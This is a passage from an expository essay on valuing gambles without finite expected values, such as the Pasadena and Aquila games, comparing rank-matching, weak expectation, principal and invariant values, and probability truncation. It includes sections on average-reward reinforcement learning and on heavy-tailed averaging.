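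The Pasadena game's losses have a total probability of 1/3, so they fill the first third of its line. There is no largest loss, but the smallest, −2, runs from 1/12 to 1/3. The payoff of 2 runs from 1/3 to 5/6, and 8/3 runs from 5/6 to 23/24. Adding 1 to every payoff doesn't change their order or probabilities, so the Altadena line has −1, 3 and 11/3 in the same places. The gap is 1 at every point, so the integral is 1. The calculation doesn't involve a coin, so the result is the same whether or not the games share one.

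When two games use separate coins, pairing their payoffs by state can match a large gain in one game with a large loss in the other. Pairing the payoffs in order from worst to best keeps the total gap between them as small as possible, which is why Meacham calls the approach difference minimizing.

Rank matching also settles a case that Martin Peterson raised against Colyvan. In the Leningrad game, the player wins the usual St. Petersburg prize, plus a free St. Petersburg game if the first heads comes on toss 3. In the Leningradskij game, the free game comes if the first heads is on toss 2, which is twice as likely. Leningradskij seems clearly better, but matching by state gives an infinite advantage to Leningradskij in one state and to Leningrad in another. Matching by rank gives an area of only 1/8 in Leningrad's favour and an infinite area in Leningradskij's.

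This approach requires an agent to treat any two gambles with the same payoffs and probabilities as equally good. Some philosophers reject this principle, called stochastic equivalence, when payoffs are unbounded. Matching by rank also doesn't help an agent choose between the Pasadena game and doing nothing. The quantile function of doing nothing is 0 everywhere, so the integral is just the Pasadena game's own expected value, which is undefined.

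### Difference Minimizing Theory

Meacham's full theory deals with that case by adding a cut-off. The agent pairs payoffs by rank, leaves out every pair whose difference is larger than some size n, and adds up the rest. It then finds what the total approaches as n grows. This applies a principal value to the difference between two options. For the Pasadena game against doing nothing, the total approaches ln 2, so the agent should play.

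However, the total may never converge. Meacham's Varying Pasadena game has payoffs of the same sizes as the Pasadena game but with different signs. The payoffs are positive until the next one would push the total above 2, then negative until the next one would push it below 1, and so on. The first eight payoffs are 2, 2, 8/3, −4, −32/5, −32/3, −128/7 and 32. The total goes 1, 1.5, 1.83, 1.58, 1.38, 1.22, 1.07, 1.20, and keeps moving up and down between 1 and 2 forever.

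An agent seems to have a reason to prefer playing this game to not playing, since the total is positive at every cut-off. Lauwers and Vallentyne proposed giving such a game an interval as its value. Meacham uses a simpler test. One option's advantage over another "floats above 0" if the total is positive at every cut-off beyond some point, even if it never converges. An option is permissible if no alternative has an advantage over it that floats above 0.

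Under this rule, the agent must play Varying Pasadena if the alternative is nothing or a guaranteed payoff of 0.9. If the alternative is a guaranteed payoff of 1.5, the total keeps changing sign and the agent may choose either option.

The theory requires a finite or fluctuating total to meet a stability condition, under which adding the same amount to every payoff must not upset the result. Some gambles fail this condition. Suppose a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, on toss n, and a further toss decides whether the player wins or loses 2ⁿ⁺¹. The theory doesn't assign a value to the difference between this game and doing nothing, so it permits both. Meacham accepts that permitting everything is a coarse answer, and says that whether this is a fault depends on whether a plausible theory with a finer answer can be found.

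Pairing by rank has more support than cutting off large differences. It leaves every ordinary expected-value comparison unchanged and removes a dependence on coins that looks irrelevant. The cut-off is one of many possible ways to approach an infinite sum, and Meacham concedes that it is hard to give a principled argument for it. A sceptic can therefore accept that the Altadena game is better than the Pasadena game without accepting that the Pasadena game is worth ln 2.

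### The test cases about the far future

Wilkinson applies the rank-matching rule, without a cut-off, to his five test cases. It gives the verdicts he thinks are correct in the first three. The two breakfast cereals have identical quantile functions, so the difference is 0. Saving a child's life raises the quantile function by s at every point, so the difference is s. A campaign for better institutions tilts the Skewed Aquila game towards good futures, which raises the quantile function everywhere, so the campaign ranks as better.

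In that third case, the area between the two functions is infinite, however small the tilt. An agent following the rule would therefore choose even the smallest lasting improvement in the odds of a good future over any finite benefit today. Wilkinson finds the same result for stronger rules and acknowledges that it may seem counterintuitive.

The rule fails on the fourth case, reducing the risk of extinction. Suppose an agent can raise the chance of reaching the Aquila game from 50 to 51 per cent, and that extinction before then has a value of 0. The difference between the options is one hundredth of the Aquila game's expected value. That expected value is undefined with or without a tilt towards good or bad futures, so the difference is undefined too. The fifth case has the same problem because it combines a change in survival with other changes.

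Wilkinson concludes that the rule is inadequate because it would give an agent no guidance in any decision that affects humanity's chance of survival. Other philosophers have accepted the gap on the grounds that games like Pasadena are peculiar and nobody knows how they compare with the status quo. How much the gap matters depends on how seriously one takes the model of clusters spreading through space. An agent that takes it seriously needs a rule that can compare more options. According to Wilkinson, Meacham's full theory, with its cut-off, can rank all five pairs.

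### Differential values in reinforcement learning

Engineers use a similar subtraction when they drop the discount factor. Without discounting, the total reward of a policy (a rule for choosing actions) is typically infinite, as Jonsson (2017) notes in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*. A policy that earns 1 at every step forever has the same infinite total as one that earns 2. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026), the textbook writers Sutton and Barto still want to remove discounting from the problem definition and judge policies by their average reward.

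A policy's average reward, g, is the limit of its expected total over the first T steps divided by T, as T grows. The average leaves out anything that happens only for a while, so these methods also use a differential value: the expected total of reward in excess of the average. For a program that starts in situation s and then receives rewards R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on, this is

v(s) = E[(R₁ − g) + (R₂ − g) + (R₃ − g) + …]

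where E means the expected value. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) defines the same quantity as the limit of the expected total after T steps minus T times g. Three simple policies, each with fixed rewards, show how it works.

| Policy | Rewards | Total after T steps, for large T | Average | Differential value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 1, 1, 1, … | T + 4 | 1 | 4 |
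| B | 0, 3, 1, 1, … | T + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 for ten steps, then 2, 2, 2, … | 2T − 20 | 2 | −20 |

Policies A and B have infinite totals and equal averages, but A's running total stays 3 ahead of B's, and their differential values also differ by 3. Subtracting B's rewards from A's step by step gives the same result, 5 − 2 + 0 + 0 + … = 3. Differential values can rank policies this way only when their averages are equal. Policy C has a higher average and by far the lowest differential value, yet its running total overtakes A's at step 25 and its lead keeps growing.

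Differential values also help a program choose between single actions. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) uses costs instead of rewards. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice.) Under the paper's assumptions, taking any one action and then returning to the same policy leaves the long-run average cost unchanged, so the program must compare actions by the total cost each adds above that average.

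A program usually has to learn both g and the differential values. After moving from situation s to situation s′ with reward R, it shifts its estimate of v(s) towards R − g + v(s′), using its current estimates of g and v(s′). Adding the same constant to every value would change v(s) and this target equally, so only the differences between the values matter.

Having to estimate g adds another source of error. Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, show that programmers can measure the error in a value estimate either as the target minus the prediction or as the change the update made to the prediction, divided by the step size. The two measures are equal when a program stores its values in a table but can differ when it uses a neural network. In tests on a pendulum task and the Atari game Breakout, the gap was wider with more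 complex networks. Average-reward methods use this error to calculate other quantities, so the choice of measure can affect how well they perform.

*Relative Value Learning* (Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling, 2026) trains a critic to predict the difference between the values of two situations without estimating either value separately. An ordinary critic's estimates could all drift upwards by 1,000 without changing the differences between them. This critic can't make that error, though it could still learn the wrong differences. On 49 Atari games, the method was competitive with standard PPO, a widely used training algorithm. It is the closest engineering counterpart to Colyvan's rule, but it assumes discounting and bounded rewards, so the separate values it avoids calculating still exist.

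### The overtaking criterion

Some economists and engineers compare policies by the running total of the difference between their rewards. Under the overtaking criterion, one policy is at least as good as another if, for every positive amount, however small, this total eventually stops falling below zero by more than that amount. For A over B, the total goes 5, 3, 3, 3, so A is better. This test nearly matches Meacham's test of whether an advantage floats above 0, except that the agent extends the sum to later times instead of larger payoffs. The order of adding is also less arbitrary than in the Pasadena game, because rewards arrive one after another.

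The overtaking criterion also leaves some options unranked. In an example from Jonsson, one action leads to the rewards 2, 0, 2, 0, … and the other to c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …. If c is 0.5, the running difference between their total rewards alternates between 1.5 and −0.5, so neither action overtakes the other. The average reward is 1 for both actions, whatever the value of c.

The differential values don't converge either. For the first action, the rewards minus the average are 1, −1, 1, −1, …, so their running total alternates between 1 and 0. Researchers often exclude such cases by assuming the system doesn't fall into a fixed cycle. Another method, average overtaking, averages the running difference between the two actions' total rewards. That average is 1 − c, which is 0.5 here, so the agent should take the first action. If c were greater than 1, it should take the second.

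Jonsson gives a good reason to prefer average overtaking. He sets out five conditions for ranking streams of rewards. One is that swapping the rewards at two times makes a stream no better or worse, which resembles Wilkinson's Impartiality. Another is that adding the same stream to both options preserves their ranking, so only the difference between them matters, as in Colyvan's rule. He considers problems with finitely many situations and actions, and policies that choose based only on the current situation. If one of these policies is best under any ranking that meets the five conditions, it is also best under average overtaking.

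All of this deals with totals that become infinite because the rewards never stop, and it doesn't help when the reward at a single step has no expected value. *Implicit Updates for Average-Reward Temporal Difference Learning* (2025), for example, assumes that every reward lies between 0 and 1, and makes a further assumption to guarantee that the long-run average exists.

Suppose instead that one policy plays a new Pasadena game at every step, and another plays an Altadena game using the same coin tosses. Colyvan's rule gives the Altadena policy an advantage of 1 at each step, because it subtracts one policy's payoff from the other's before taking an expectation. An average-reward method can't make this comparison, because it first subtracts each policy's own expected average, and neither policy has one.

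## Weak expectation: value as the average over many repetitions

Matching payoffs by rank puts the Altadena game above the Pasadena game but can't compare either game with doing nothing. Easwaran (2008), in *Strong and weak expectations*, proposed a rule that can make this comparison by valuing a gamble at what its average payoff tends to be over many plays.

### Two ways for an average to settle

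For an ordinary gamble, the average payoff of many independent plays approaches the expected value in two senses. The strong law of large numbers concerns a single endless run, with the average recalculated after every play. With probability one, this running average eventually comes within any chosen distance of the expected value and stays there. The weak law concerns a number of plays, n, fixed in advance. The chance that the average is further away than the chosen distance shrinks to zero as n grows. The weak law can hold even if the running average strays beyond that distance infinitely often, as long as it does so rarely enough that it is unlikely to be outside at any particular large n.

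Easwaran's weak expectation is the number μ for which the weak law holds. If Sₙ is the total payoff of n independent plays, then for every distance δ above zero,

P(|Sₙ/n − μ| ≥ δ) → 0 as n grows.

If a gamble has a finite expected value, its weak expectation is the same number. The Pasadena game has a weak expectation of ln 2, even though its running average does not converge in the strong sense.

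Both facts come from the game's rare large payoffs. Among n plays, a payoff larger than n shifts the average by more than 1. The chance of at least one such payoff is about 11.5 per cent in a thousand plays, 5.8 per cent in a million and 2.9 per cent in a billion. It keeps falling towards zero, which is why the weak law can hold. Over an endless run, however, the chances of a payoff larger than n on play n add up to infinity over all n. Since the plays are independent, infinitely many such payoffs will occur, so the shifts never stop. They are very far apart, with an expected number of about a third between the millionth play and the billionth.

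Vallentyne and Lauwers (2014), in *Decision theory without finite standard expected value*, give a test for a finite weak expectation, taken from probability textbooks. First, the probability of a payoff larger than x in absolute value must fall faster than 1/x as x grows. Second, the expected value, with those payoffs counted as zero, must approach a finite limit, which is the weak expectation.

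In the Pasadena game, the payoff on toss n has size 2ⁿ/n and the probability of a larger one is 1/2ⁿ, so their product is 1/n. As x rises from this payoff size to the next, the product of x and the probability of a payoff larger than x climbs to nearly 2/(n + 1), which also goes to zero as n grows. Since the payoffs never get smaller from one toss to the next, raising x includes them in the order of the tosses, and the expected value from payoffs no larger than x approaches ln 2. This doesn't require assuming that the order of the tosses is special, because the behaviour of long averages determines an order by size.

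Like rank matching, this rule puts the Altadena game exactly 1 above the Pasadena game. It also gives each game a value of its own, so a one-in-a-billion chance of a Pasadena game no longer upsets the choice of breakfast cereal. That chance adds about 0.7 billionths to the value of either cereal. Vallentyne and Lauwers also apply the rule to differences between options. If one option pays the St. Petersburg prize and another pays the same prize plus the Pasadena payoff on the same tosses, both are infinitely valuable, but the second is better by ln 2.

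They also allow infinite weak expectations, for games whose average becomes ever more likely to exceed any given number. One of their examples raises every gain in the Pasadena game by 1 per cent and leaves the losses unchanged. Its weak expectation is infinite, because the extra gains add 0.01 × (1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …), which grows without limit. But the sum grows so slowly that the number of plays needed to raise a typical average by 1 would have more than 10⁸⁵ digits. It is hard to believe that such a small change in the prizes makes a single play worth any price, however high.

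### From the long run to a single play

The standard axioms don't determine what the Pasadena game is worth, so the case for ln 2 needs other support. In *Complex Expectations*, Hájek and Nover (2008) describe Terrence Fine's result that any finite values for the Pasadena, Altadena and St. Petersburg games are consistent with those axioms. An agent could prefer Pasadena to Altadena, or value the St. Petersburg game at 1 even though that game never pays less than 2. Hájek and Nover take the result as a reductio of the standard theory.

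Easwaran argues from the long run instead. An agent who repeatedly pays slightly more than the weak expectation for a gamble will very probably end up behind, as will one who repeatedly sells it for slightly less. Each play in the series is the same gamble as a single play, so he concludes that the agent should use the weak expectation for a single play as well.

The claim about the series of plays is a theorem, but the series may have to be extraordinarily long. Suppose an agent pays 0.8 a play, which is about 0.1 too much. Even over a billion plays, there is a 37 per cent chance that at least one payoff will be big enough to move the average by 0.1. Getting that chance below 1 per cent takes more than 10²⁹⁷ plays.

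A larger difficulty is that "very probably behind" leaves out how far behind or ahead. An agent that maximizes expected value doesn't normally turn down a bet just because it will probably lose. Sprenger and Heesen argue that Easwaran's reasoning works only if the agent may neglect outcomes below some small probability, and that this permission would justify contradictory values for the same bet. Suppose the agent is valuing the average of any fixed number of Pasadena plays and may ignore outcomes with a total probability of one in a million. If it ignores the worst outcomes, its losses are limited but its gains are not, so the expected value is infinite. If it ignores the best ones, the expected value is minus infinity. One could require it to ignore both ends evenly, but Sprenger and Heesen reply that this assumes a privileged way of neglecting outcomes, just as earlier solutions assumed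 a privileged order of adding.

That criticism of the argument seems right, but it doesn't show that ln 2 is the wrong value. Goodsell's symmetry axioms give the same value without relying on repetition.

The step from many plays to one has critics. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that a weak expectation can be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth, and that nobody should rely on it without further information. In a simpler modification, the Pasadena game also offers a one-in-a-trillion chance of winning a further 100 trillion. This raises the weak expectation from 0.7 to 100.7, though someone who plays once will almost certainly not win the extra prize.

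A defender can correctly answer that ordinary expected values behave the same way. But an agent can have reasons for following ordinary expected values that don't depend on playing again, such as the axioms from which theorists derive the rule. Easwaran's case for the weak expectation rests on repetition, so it is more vulnerable when the choice won't be repeated. Vallentyne and Lauwers, who build on his rule, disagree about how widely it applies. Vallentyne finds it compelling in general, while Lauwers accepts it for one-stage lotteries but not for compound ones, whose prizes are further lotteries.

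Long-run averages can differ from expected values even when every expected value exists. Pruss (2022) points out that people often defend expected value by appeal to the strong law of large numbers, and that betting by expected value in an infinite run can be disastrous when the law's conditions fail. For example, if bet n wins 2ⁿ⁺¹ with probability 1/2ⁿ and otherwise loses 1, each bet has an expected value slightly above 1. But the chances of winning add up to only 1, so with probability one the agent wins only finitely many bets, and its average payoff tends to −1.

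Sprenger and Heesen find a role for weak expectations when utility is bounded. They consider a contract that pays the average of n plays of a game with weak expectation μ. For any group of agents whose utility rises continuously with money but stays between common limits, they prove that the price at which each agent values the contract approaches μ as n grows. If utility lies between −1 and 1, for example, and the average is close to μ with probability 0.999, the remaining cases can change the contract's expected utility by at most 0.002.

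So agents who disagree about a single Pasadena game will come to agree that its long-run average is worth ln 2. The theorem doesn't determine the price of one play, which still depends on an agent's attitude to very large gains and losses. It also doesn't cover the total of n plays, because bounded utility isn't proportional to money. Every gamble has an expected utility when utility is bounded, so the weak expectation here describes what ordinary valuations converge to and isn't needed to replace them.

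### Games whose averages never settle

Bartha proved in *Making Do Without Expectations* that some games similar to the Pasadena game have no weak expectation either, so someone who accepts Easwaran's rule will still need another rule to value them.

Vallentyne and Lauwers give examples of two ways this can happen. The first is the game that failed Meacham's stability condition, which they call the symmetric St. Petersburg game. The player wins or loses 2ⁿ⁺¹ when the first heads comes on toss n. The tails are too heavy because x times the probability of a payoff larger than x never drops below 2 once x reaches 4. The second example works like Meacham's Varying Pasadena game, except that its partial sums keep moving between 0 and 1. Its tails are thin enough, but there is no limit for the average to approach.

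The wandering game gets the interval [0, 1] as its value. An option worth [3, 4] is then at least as good as one worth [2, 3], while [3, 10] and [4, 6] remain unranked. The symmetric St. Petersburg game gets the interval from minus infinity to infinity, which does not help the agent choose.

The Agnesi game fails more strikingly, because averaging it has no effect at all. The reason is easiest to see from its characteristic function, a transform that fully determines a gamble's distribution. For the total of independent plays, the characteristic functions multiply. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, give the formula for a whole family of heavy-tailed distributions, and for the Agnesi game it reduces to e^(−|θ|). Dividing the total by n replaces θ with θ/n, so the average of n plays has the characteristic function

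(e^(−|θ|/n))ⁿ = e^(−|θ|),

which is that of one play. The average of a million plays has the same 6 per cent chance of lying more than 10 from zero as a single play does.

Wilkinson makes a similar claim about the Aquila game, his model of the far future. He writes that however many plays an agent averages, the result will be "just as spread out" as one play. This understates the problem, because the average spreads out further as the number of plays grows. He is right that the game has no weak expectation, and so weak expectations can't rank any of his five test cases.

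The game's density falls like 1/|v|^(3/2), so with b set to 1, the probability of a payoff further than x from zero is about 0.83/√x for large x. In half of all batches of n plays, at least one payoff is larger in size than about 1.4n². That payoff alone contributes more than about 1.4n in size to the average.

| Plays averaged | Size that the largest payoff exceeds half the time | Its effect on the average |
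|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 million | 1,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.4 trillion | 1.4 million |

Half of all single plays, by comparison, land within about 2.4 of zero. The characteristic function gives the same rate of growth. The symmetric member of Chen and Wang's family with tails that fall at this rate has the function e^(−√|θ|), and the average of n plays has

(e^(−√(|θ|/n)))ⁿ = e^(−√(n|θ|)),

which is the function of one play with every payoff multiplied by n. The Aquila game isn't exactly this distribution, but its long averages widen in the same proportion.

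### Pooling losses, critics and simulated futures

When the only possible outcomes are losses, averaging can make matters worse. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, studied Pareto losses, for which the probability of a loss above x is 1/x^α for every x above 1. The expected loss is infinite when α is 1 or less. They proved that in this case, spreading a stake over several independent losses with the same α makes the total loss more likely to exceed any given level above 1 than holding a single loss does.

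For two losses with α = 1, each with half the stake, the proof is short. Neither loss can be below 1, so their average reaches x whenever either of them reaches 2x − 1. The probability that at least one does so is

2/(2x − 1) − 1/(2x − 1)² = (4x − 3)/(2x − 1)²,

which is already more than 1/x, the probability for a single loss. An exact calculation for x = 10 gives 11.5 per cent for the average and 10 per cent for the single loss. With α = 1/2, the figures are 44 and 32 per cent.

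Pooling makes each share smaller but gives the holder more chances of sharing in a disaster, and with tails this heavy the extra chances outweigh the smaller shares. This cannot happen when expected losses are finite. If the payoffs are gains, spreading the stake is better. Averages of symmetric gambles such as the Aquila game may spread wider in both directions, so neither the average nor the single play dominates.

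*Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* (2026) traces the discovery that diversification can backfire to Fama in 1965. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (2024) extends this result by showing that the more evenly spread of two portfolios has the larger tail. But *On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean* (2025) notes that diversification backfires for only some distributions without a finite mean. Chen and Wang list real data that infinite-mean models fit well, including losses from nuclear accidents and cyber attacks, both with estimates of α between 0.6 and 0.7. Actual losses must have some upper limit, but a sample may give no indication of what it is.

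The same arithmetic applies to an agent that averages the outputs of several critics. Suppose each critic overestimates a value by an independent amount with a Pareto tail and α = 1/2. The average of two critics would be too high by more than 10 in 44 per cent of cases, compared with 32 per cent for one critic and about 24 per cent for the middle value of three. Averaging can also make large errors more likely when the errors share a cause. *Risk sharing for background risk models with infinite mean* (2026) proves versions of this result for losses that all depend on a common risk. None of these theorems shows that real critics err in this way, and a critic whose outputs stay between −100 and 100 can't have errors with a Pareto tail.

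An agent that estimates value by averaging simulated futures faces the problem if its model of the world contains something like an Aquila game. Suppose it compares an Aquila game with the same game plus a bonus of 1 on every outcome. After a thousand separate simulations of each, the two averages will typically differ by thousands, and the bonus will have almost no effect on which average is higher. With a million simulations of each, the typical gap would be about a thousand times wider.

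Chen and Wang advise relying on order statistics, such as the median, when an infinite mean is possible. The median of a thousand Agnesi plays lies within 0.1 of zero about 95 per cent of the time. But a median does not depend on how bad the worst outcomes are. The Pasadena game has a median of 2, and its median would still be 2 if all its losses were a million times larger.

For the two options with the bonus, the agent could instead use the same random draws for both and average the differences. This applies Colyvan's rule by simulation. The Aquila payoffs cancel in every pair, so one pair is enough to reveal the bonus of 1. Like Colyvan's rule, the method fails when the options differ in the chance that the Aquila game is played.

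## Truncation: leaving out extreme payoffs or tiny probabilities

Averaging many plays of the Aquila game does not give it a value. An agent can get a number by leaving out the game's most extreme outcomes and calculating the expected value of the rest. The meaning of that number depends on which outcomes the agent leaves out and whether it later adds them back.

| Method | What the agent leaves out | What happens to the cut |
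|---|---|---|
| Principal value | Gains and losses larger than n | n grows without limit |
| Invariant value | An equal share ε of the best and the worst outcomes | ε shrinks to zero |
| Discounting small probabilities | Every outcome less likely than a threshold | The threshold stays where it is |
| Truncated mean | Observed rewards above a cut-off | The cut-off rises as observations accumulate |

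Principal and invariant values are limits, so every payoff counts in the end. An agent that discounts small probabilities ignores the same outcomes for good. (Clipping, which engineers often apply to rewards, replaces an extreme payoff with the largest allowed one instead of leaving it out.)

### Moving a cut-off on payoff size outwards

Easwaran proposed principal values in 2014, six years after weak expectations. As Wilkinson formulates the rule, the value of a gamble X is

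PV(X) = lim E(Xₙ) as n → ∞,

where Xₙ is the same gamble with 0 in place of every payoff above n or below −n. In the Pasadena game, a cut-off of 10 keeps the first five outcomes and gives 0.78. A cut-off of 1,000 keeps thirteen and gives 0.73, a cut-off of a million keeps 24 and gives 0.67, and the limit is ln 2.

The test for a weak expectation uses the same limit as the principal value but also requires thin tails. Without that requirement, the principal value also covers the Agnesi and Aquila games, and it is 0 for both because their gains and losses cancel.

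Dropping that requirement creates a new problem. In the symmetric St. Petersburg game, where the player wins or loses 2ⁿ⁺¹ with equal probability, gains and losses again cancel, so the principal value is 0. If every payoff is raised by 1, the new game should be worth 1. With a cut-off of 1,025, its truncated value is 0.998. But with a cut-off of 1,024, the agent leaves out the gain of 1,025 and keeps the matching loss of 1,023, so the truncated value drops to −0.003. The same drop happens near every power of 2, so the truncated value does not converge as the cut-off grows.

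Easwaran therefore also requires stable tails. In effect, the probability of a payoff landing within a fixed distance of the cut-off, multiplied by the cut-off, must shrink to zero as the cut-off grows. A small bonus then pushes only a negligible part of the gamble past the cut-off. The Aquila game meets this condition even though its tails are much heavier than those of the coin game. Its payoffs are spread smoothly, so a band one unit wide near 10,000 contributes only about 0.002 to the truncated value. The coin game fails the condition because its payoffs are concentrated at isolated values.

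### Cutting equal shares from both ends

Wilkinson's Invariant Value Theory applies the cut to the quantile function Q, which lists a gamble's payoffs from worst to best along a line from 0 to 1. The agent ignores a share ε at each end, takes the area under the rest, and lets ε shrink:

IV(X) = lim ∫ Q(x) dx, taken from ε to 1 − ε, as ε → 0.

In the Pasadena game, cutting ε = 1/12 from each end of the line leaves payoffs of −2 over a length of 1/4, 2 over a length of 1/2 and 8/3 over a length of 1/12. The area is −0.5 + 1 + 0.22 = 0.72. Cutting 1/48 from each end gives 0.717, and the limit as ε approaches 0 is again ln 2. Wilkinson reports that invariant values agree with weak expectations wherever those exist.

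This cut needs no stability condition. A bonus of s raises the whole quantile function by s, so it adds s(1 − 2ε) to the area, and this added amount approaches s as ε approaches 0. The symmetric St. Petersburg game with a bonus of 1 is therefore worth 1.

Neither kind of limit can by itself rank two Aquila games that both tilt towards good futures, since both games come out as infinite. Wilkinson therefore subtracts one quantile function from the other before taking the limit, as in Meacham's version of relative expectation. The resulting rule, Invariant Value Theory*, ranks all five of his test cases the way he wants.

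| Case | Advantage of intervening as ε shrinks |
|---|---|
| No Change | 0 throughout |
| Improving the Present | Approaches s |
| Improving the Future | Positive and growing without limit |
| Reducing Extinction Risk | 0 for a symmetric game; otherwise grows without limit in the direction of the tilt |
| Multifarious Changes | Depends on the bonus, tilt and chance of survival, but always settles the ranking |

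Wilkinson writes in a footnote that principal values can also settle all five cases. This is true only if the agent also subtracts first when using principal values, for the same reason.

However, Wilkinson acknowledges that his rule violates a principle called Independence. This principle requires that if one option is better than another, it stays better when the agent has the same chance of getting some third option instead of either. A small example shows how the rule violates it. Call a prize long-tailed if it is always above 1 and exceeds any larger amount x with probability 1/x. In option A, the agent pays a fee of 0.5, and then a coin toss decides whether it wins or loses a long-tailed prize. Option B gives the agent nothing. A has an invariant value of −0.5, so B is better.

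Now suppose that another coin flip determines whether the agent gets the option it chose or a long-tailed prize instead. Choosing A then beats choosing B by an amount that approaches 0.23. The extra prize supplies two thirds of the largest gains, so cutting equal shares from both ends of the distribution removes fewer of A's own gains than of its losses.

An agent that truncated by payoff size instead would still prefer B, because the truncated value of a mixture is the weighted average of the truncated values of its parts. But truncating by size fails when tails are unstable. Wilkinson cites impossibility results showing that any rule that satisfies Independence must violate one of several other plausible conditions, so some loss of this kind seems unavoidable.

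### Do gains and losses have to be cut equally?

Principal and invariant values both treat gains and losses alike. To see how much depends on this symmetry, suppose the agent instead always cuts off gains twice as far from zero as losses.

| Game | Equal cut-offs | Gains cut off twice as far out |
|---|---|---|
| Pasadena | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Agnesi | 0 | 0.22 |
| Aquila | 0 | Grows without limit |

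If we cut off losses at a million and gains at two million, the Aquila game has a truncated value of about 171, and this value keeps rising as both cut-offs move further from zero. If we swap the two cut-offs, the value instead falls towards minus infinity as they move further from zero.

The Pasadena game keeps the same value if the agent cuts off losses at n and gains at 2n, because the game has a weak expectation. The gains between n and 2n contribute at most 2n times the probability of a payoff above n, and for any gamble with a finite weak expectation, that product shrinks to zero as n grows. The value changes only if the ratio between the cut-offs keeps growing. For example, if the agent cuts off losses at n and gains at n², it includes about twice as many positive terms as negative ones, and the Pasadena game comes out at 1.04.

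Using equal cut-offs for gains and losses matters most in the cases that Wilkinson added the rule to handle. In an Aquila game where good futures are 10 per cent more likely than equally bad ones, equal cut-offs give a value of plus infinity, so raising the chance of survival is a great improvement. If the agent cuts off losses 25 per cent further out than gains, the value is minus infinity and extinction is better.

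Wilkinson answers that the symmetric cut isn't arbitrary, because it is the only one that gives the right value to symmetric gambles. If every outcome above v is matched by an equally likely outcome the same distance below v, he thinks a risk-neutral agent should be indifferent between the gamble and v for certain. Goodsell's axioms contain a similar principle. This argument is a decent reason to prefer the symmetric cut to a lopsided one, but it can't show that such gambles have a value at all, and someone who denies that they do doesn't need to choose a cut.

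### Ignoring outcomes below a fixed probability

Nicolaus Bernoulli's own answer to the St. Petersburg problem was to ignore very improbable outcomes. According to *summary tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Buffon suggested a threshold of 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the chance of a 56-year-old dying on a given day, and Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768.

Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, revived truncation as a solution to the Pasadena game, arguing that a rational agent may ignore outcomes of arbitrarily low probability. Bradley Monton argues that the agent must ignore them, and calls the probability threshold for doing so "subjective within reason".

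For the St. Petersburg game, Buffon's threshold keeps thirteen outcomes and gives a value of 13, while Condorcet's keeps seventeen and gives 17. A player might find either value acceptable. The choice of threshold matters more in the Pasadena game, because each additional outcome moves the total in the opposite direction from the one before. If a ticket costs 0.70, an agent that keeps thirteen outcomes values the game at about 0.73 and buys, but one that keeps fourteen values it at about 0.66 and declines.

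| Threshold | Outcomes counted | Value | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | 13 | 0.730 | Play |
| 1 in 20,000 | 14 | 0.659 | Decline |
| 1 in 144,768 (Condorcet) | 17 | 0.722 | Play |

An agent can also reverse its choice by describing the same outcomes more finely. Suppose someone offers it 100 to accept a 1 in 5,000 chance of losing a million. The loss counts under Buffon's threshold, so the bet is worth about −100 and the agent declines. But if the loss could fall on any of ten days, the agent might list ten losses, each with a probability of 1 in 50,000. Each is below the threshold, so the agent would ignore all ten and accept.

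Grouping outcomes by payoff doesn't fully solve this. As *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* points out, every second that passes could add a little value to the world, so outcomes alike in every important way may still differ slightly in payoff. If the ten losses ranged from 1,000,000 to 1,000,009, the agent would again ignore them all.

Pruss (2022) describes a gamble in which the player receives a whole number of dollars between −1 and some large N, with each number equally likely. If N is 99,998, the player wins about 50,000 dollars on average and can't lose more than 1. But each outcome has a probability of 1 in 100,000, which is below Buffon's threshold, so truncation removes every outcome. Pruss considers an amended rule, under which the agent discounts improbable outcomes only until their total probability reaches the threshold. He objects that this rule doesn't settle which outcomes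 to discount, since an agent could start with the smallest prizes or the largest.

Smith defends truncation by letting the threshold vary from one gamble to another, so an agent could use a lower one for Pruss's game. That restores the missing outcomes, but it leaves open which threshold to use when the ticket for the Pasadena game costs 0.70. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* instead suggests combining neighbouring payoffs until each group is probable enough to count, which also works for Pruss's game. But any rare disaster will count if its group is wide enough, so the agent needs a further rule about how wide a group may be.

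Tail discounting, which ignores only the very best and very worst outcomes, seems to be the best of the repairs. It makes the same cut used for invariant values but stops at a fixed ε. If the agent removes a share of 1 in 10,000 from each end of Pruss's game, it loses ten outcomes at each end and the value barely changes. Splitting an outcome into parts makes no difference, because the parts stay next to each other in the ranking.

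An outcome's own probability no longer decides whether it counts. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* gives the example of human extinction, which an agent should take into account even if its chance is tiny, as long as better and worse outcomes are both probable enough. The amount of probability removed still matters. In the bet above, an agent declines if it removes 1 in 20,000 from each end and accepts if it removes 1 in 8,000.

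Smith allows a threshold mainly because decision-making is a practical activity and so can't require infinite precision. Hájek criticized the proposal in the same volume, and they disagree partly about idealization. Wilkinson quotes Hájek's description of one version of the Pasadena game as "a highly idealised thought experiment about a physically impossible game". It is odd to accept that much idealization and then appeal to practical limits when the calculation becomes awkward.

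Another weakness of the appeal to precision is that leaving out improbable outcomes can produce an error of any size, whereas tolerating imprecision normally means accepting a small one. For example, ignoring a 1 in 20,000 chance of losing a billion changes an option's value by 50,000.

The errors can also accumulate. If an agent ignores a 1 in 50,000 chance of disaster in each of 50,000 choices, its overall chance of disaster is 63 per cent. It could avoid this error by evaluating the whole series at once, but it would need to know roughly how many such choices lie ahead.

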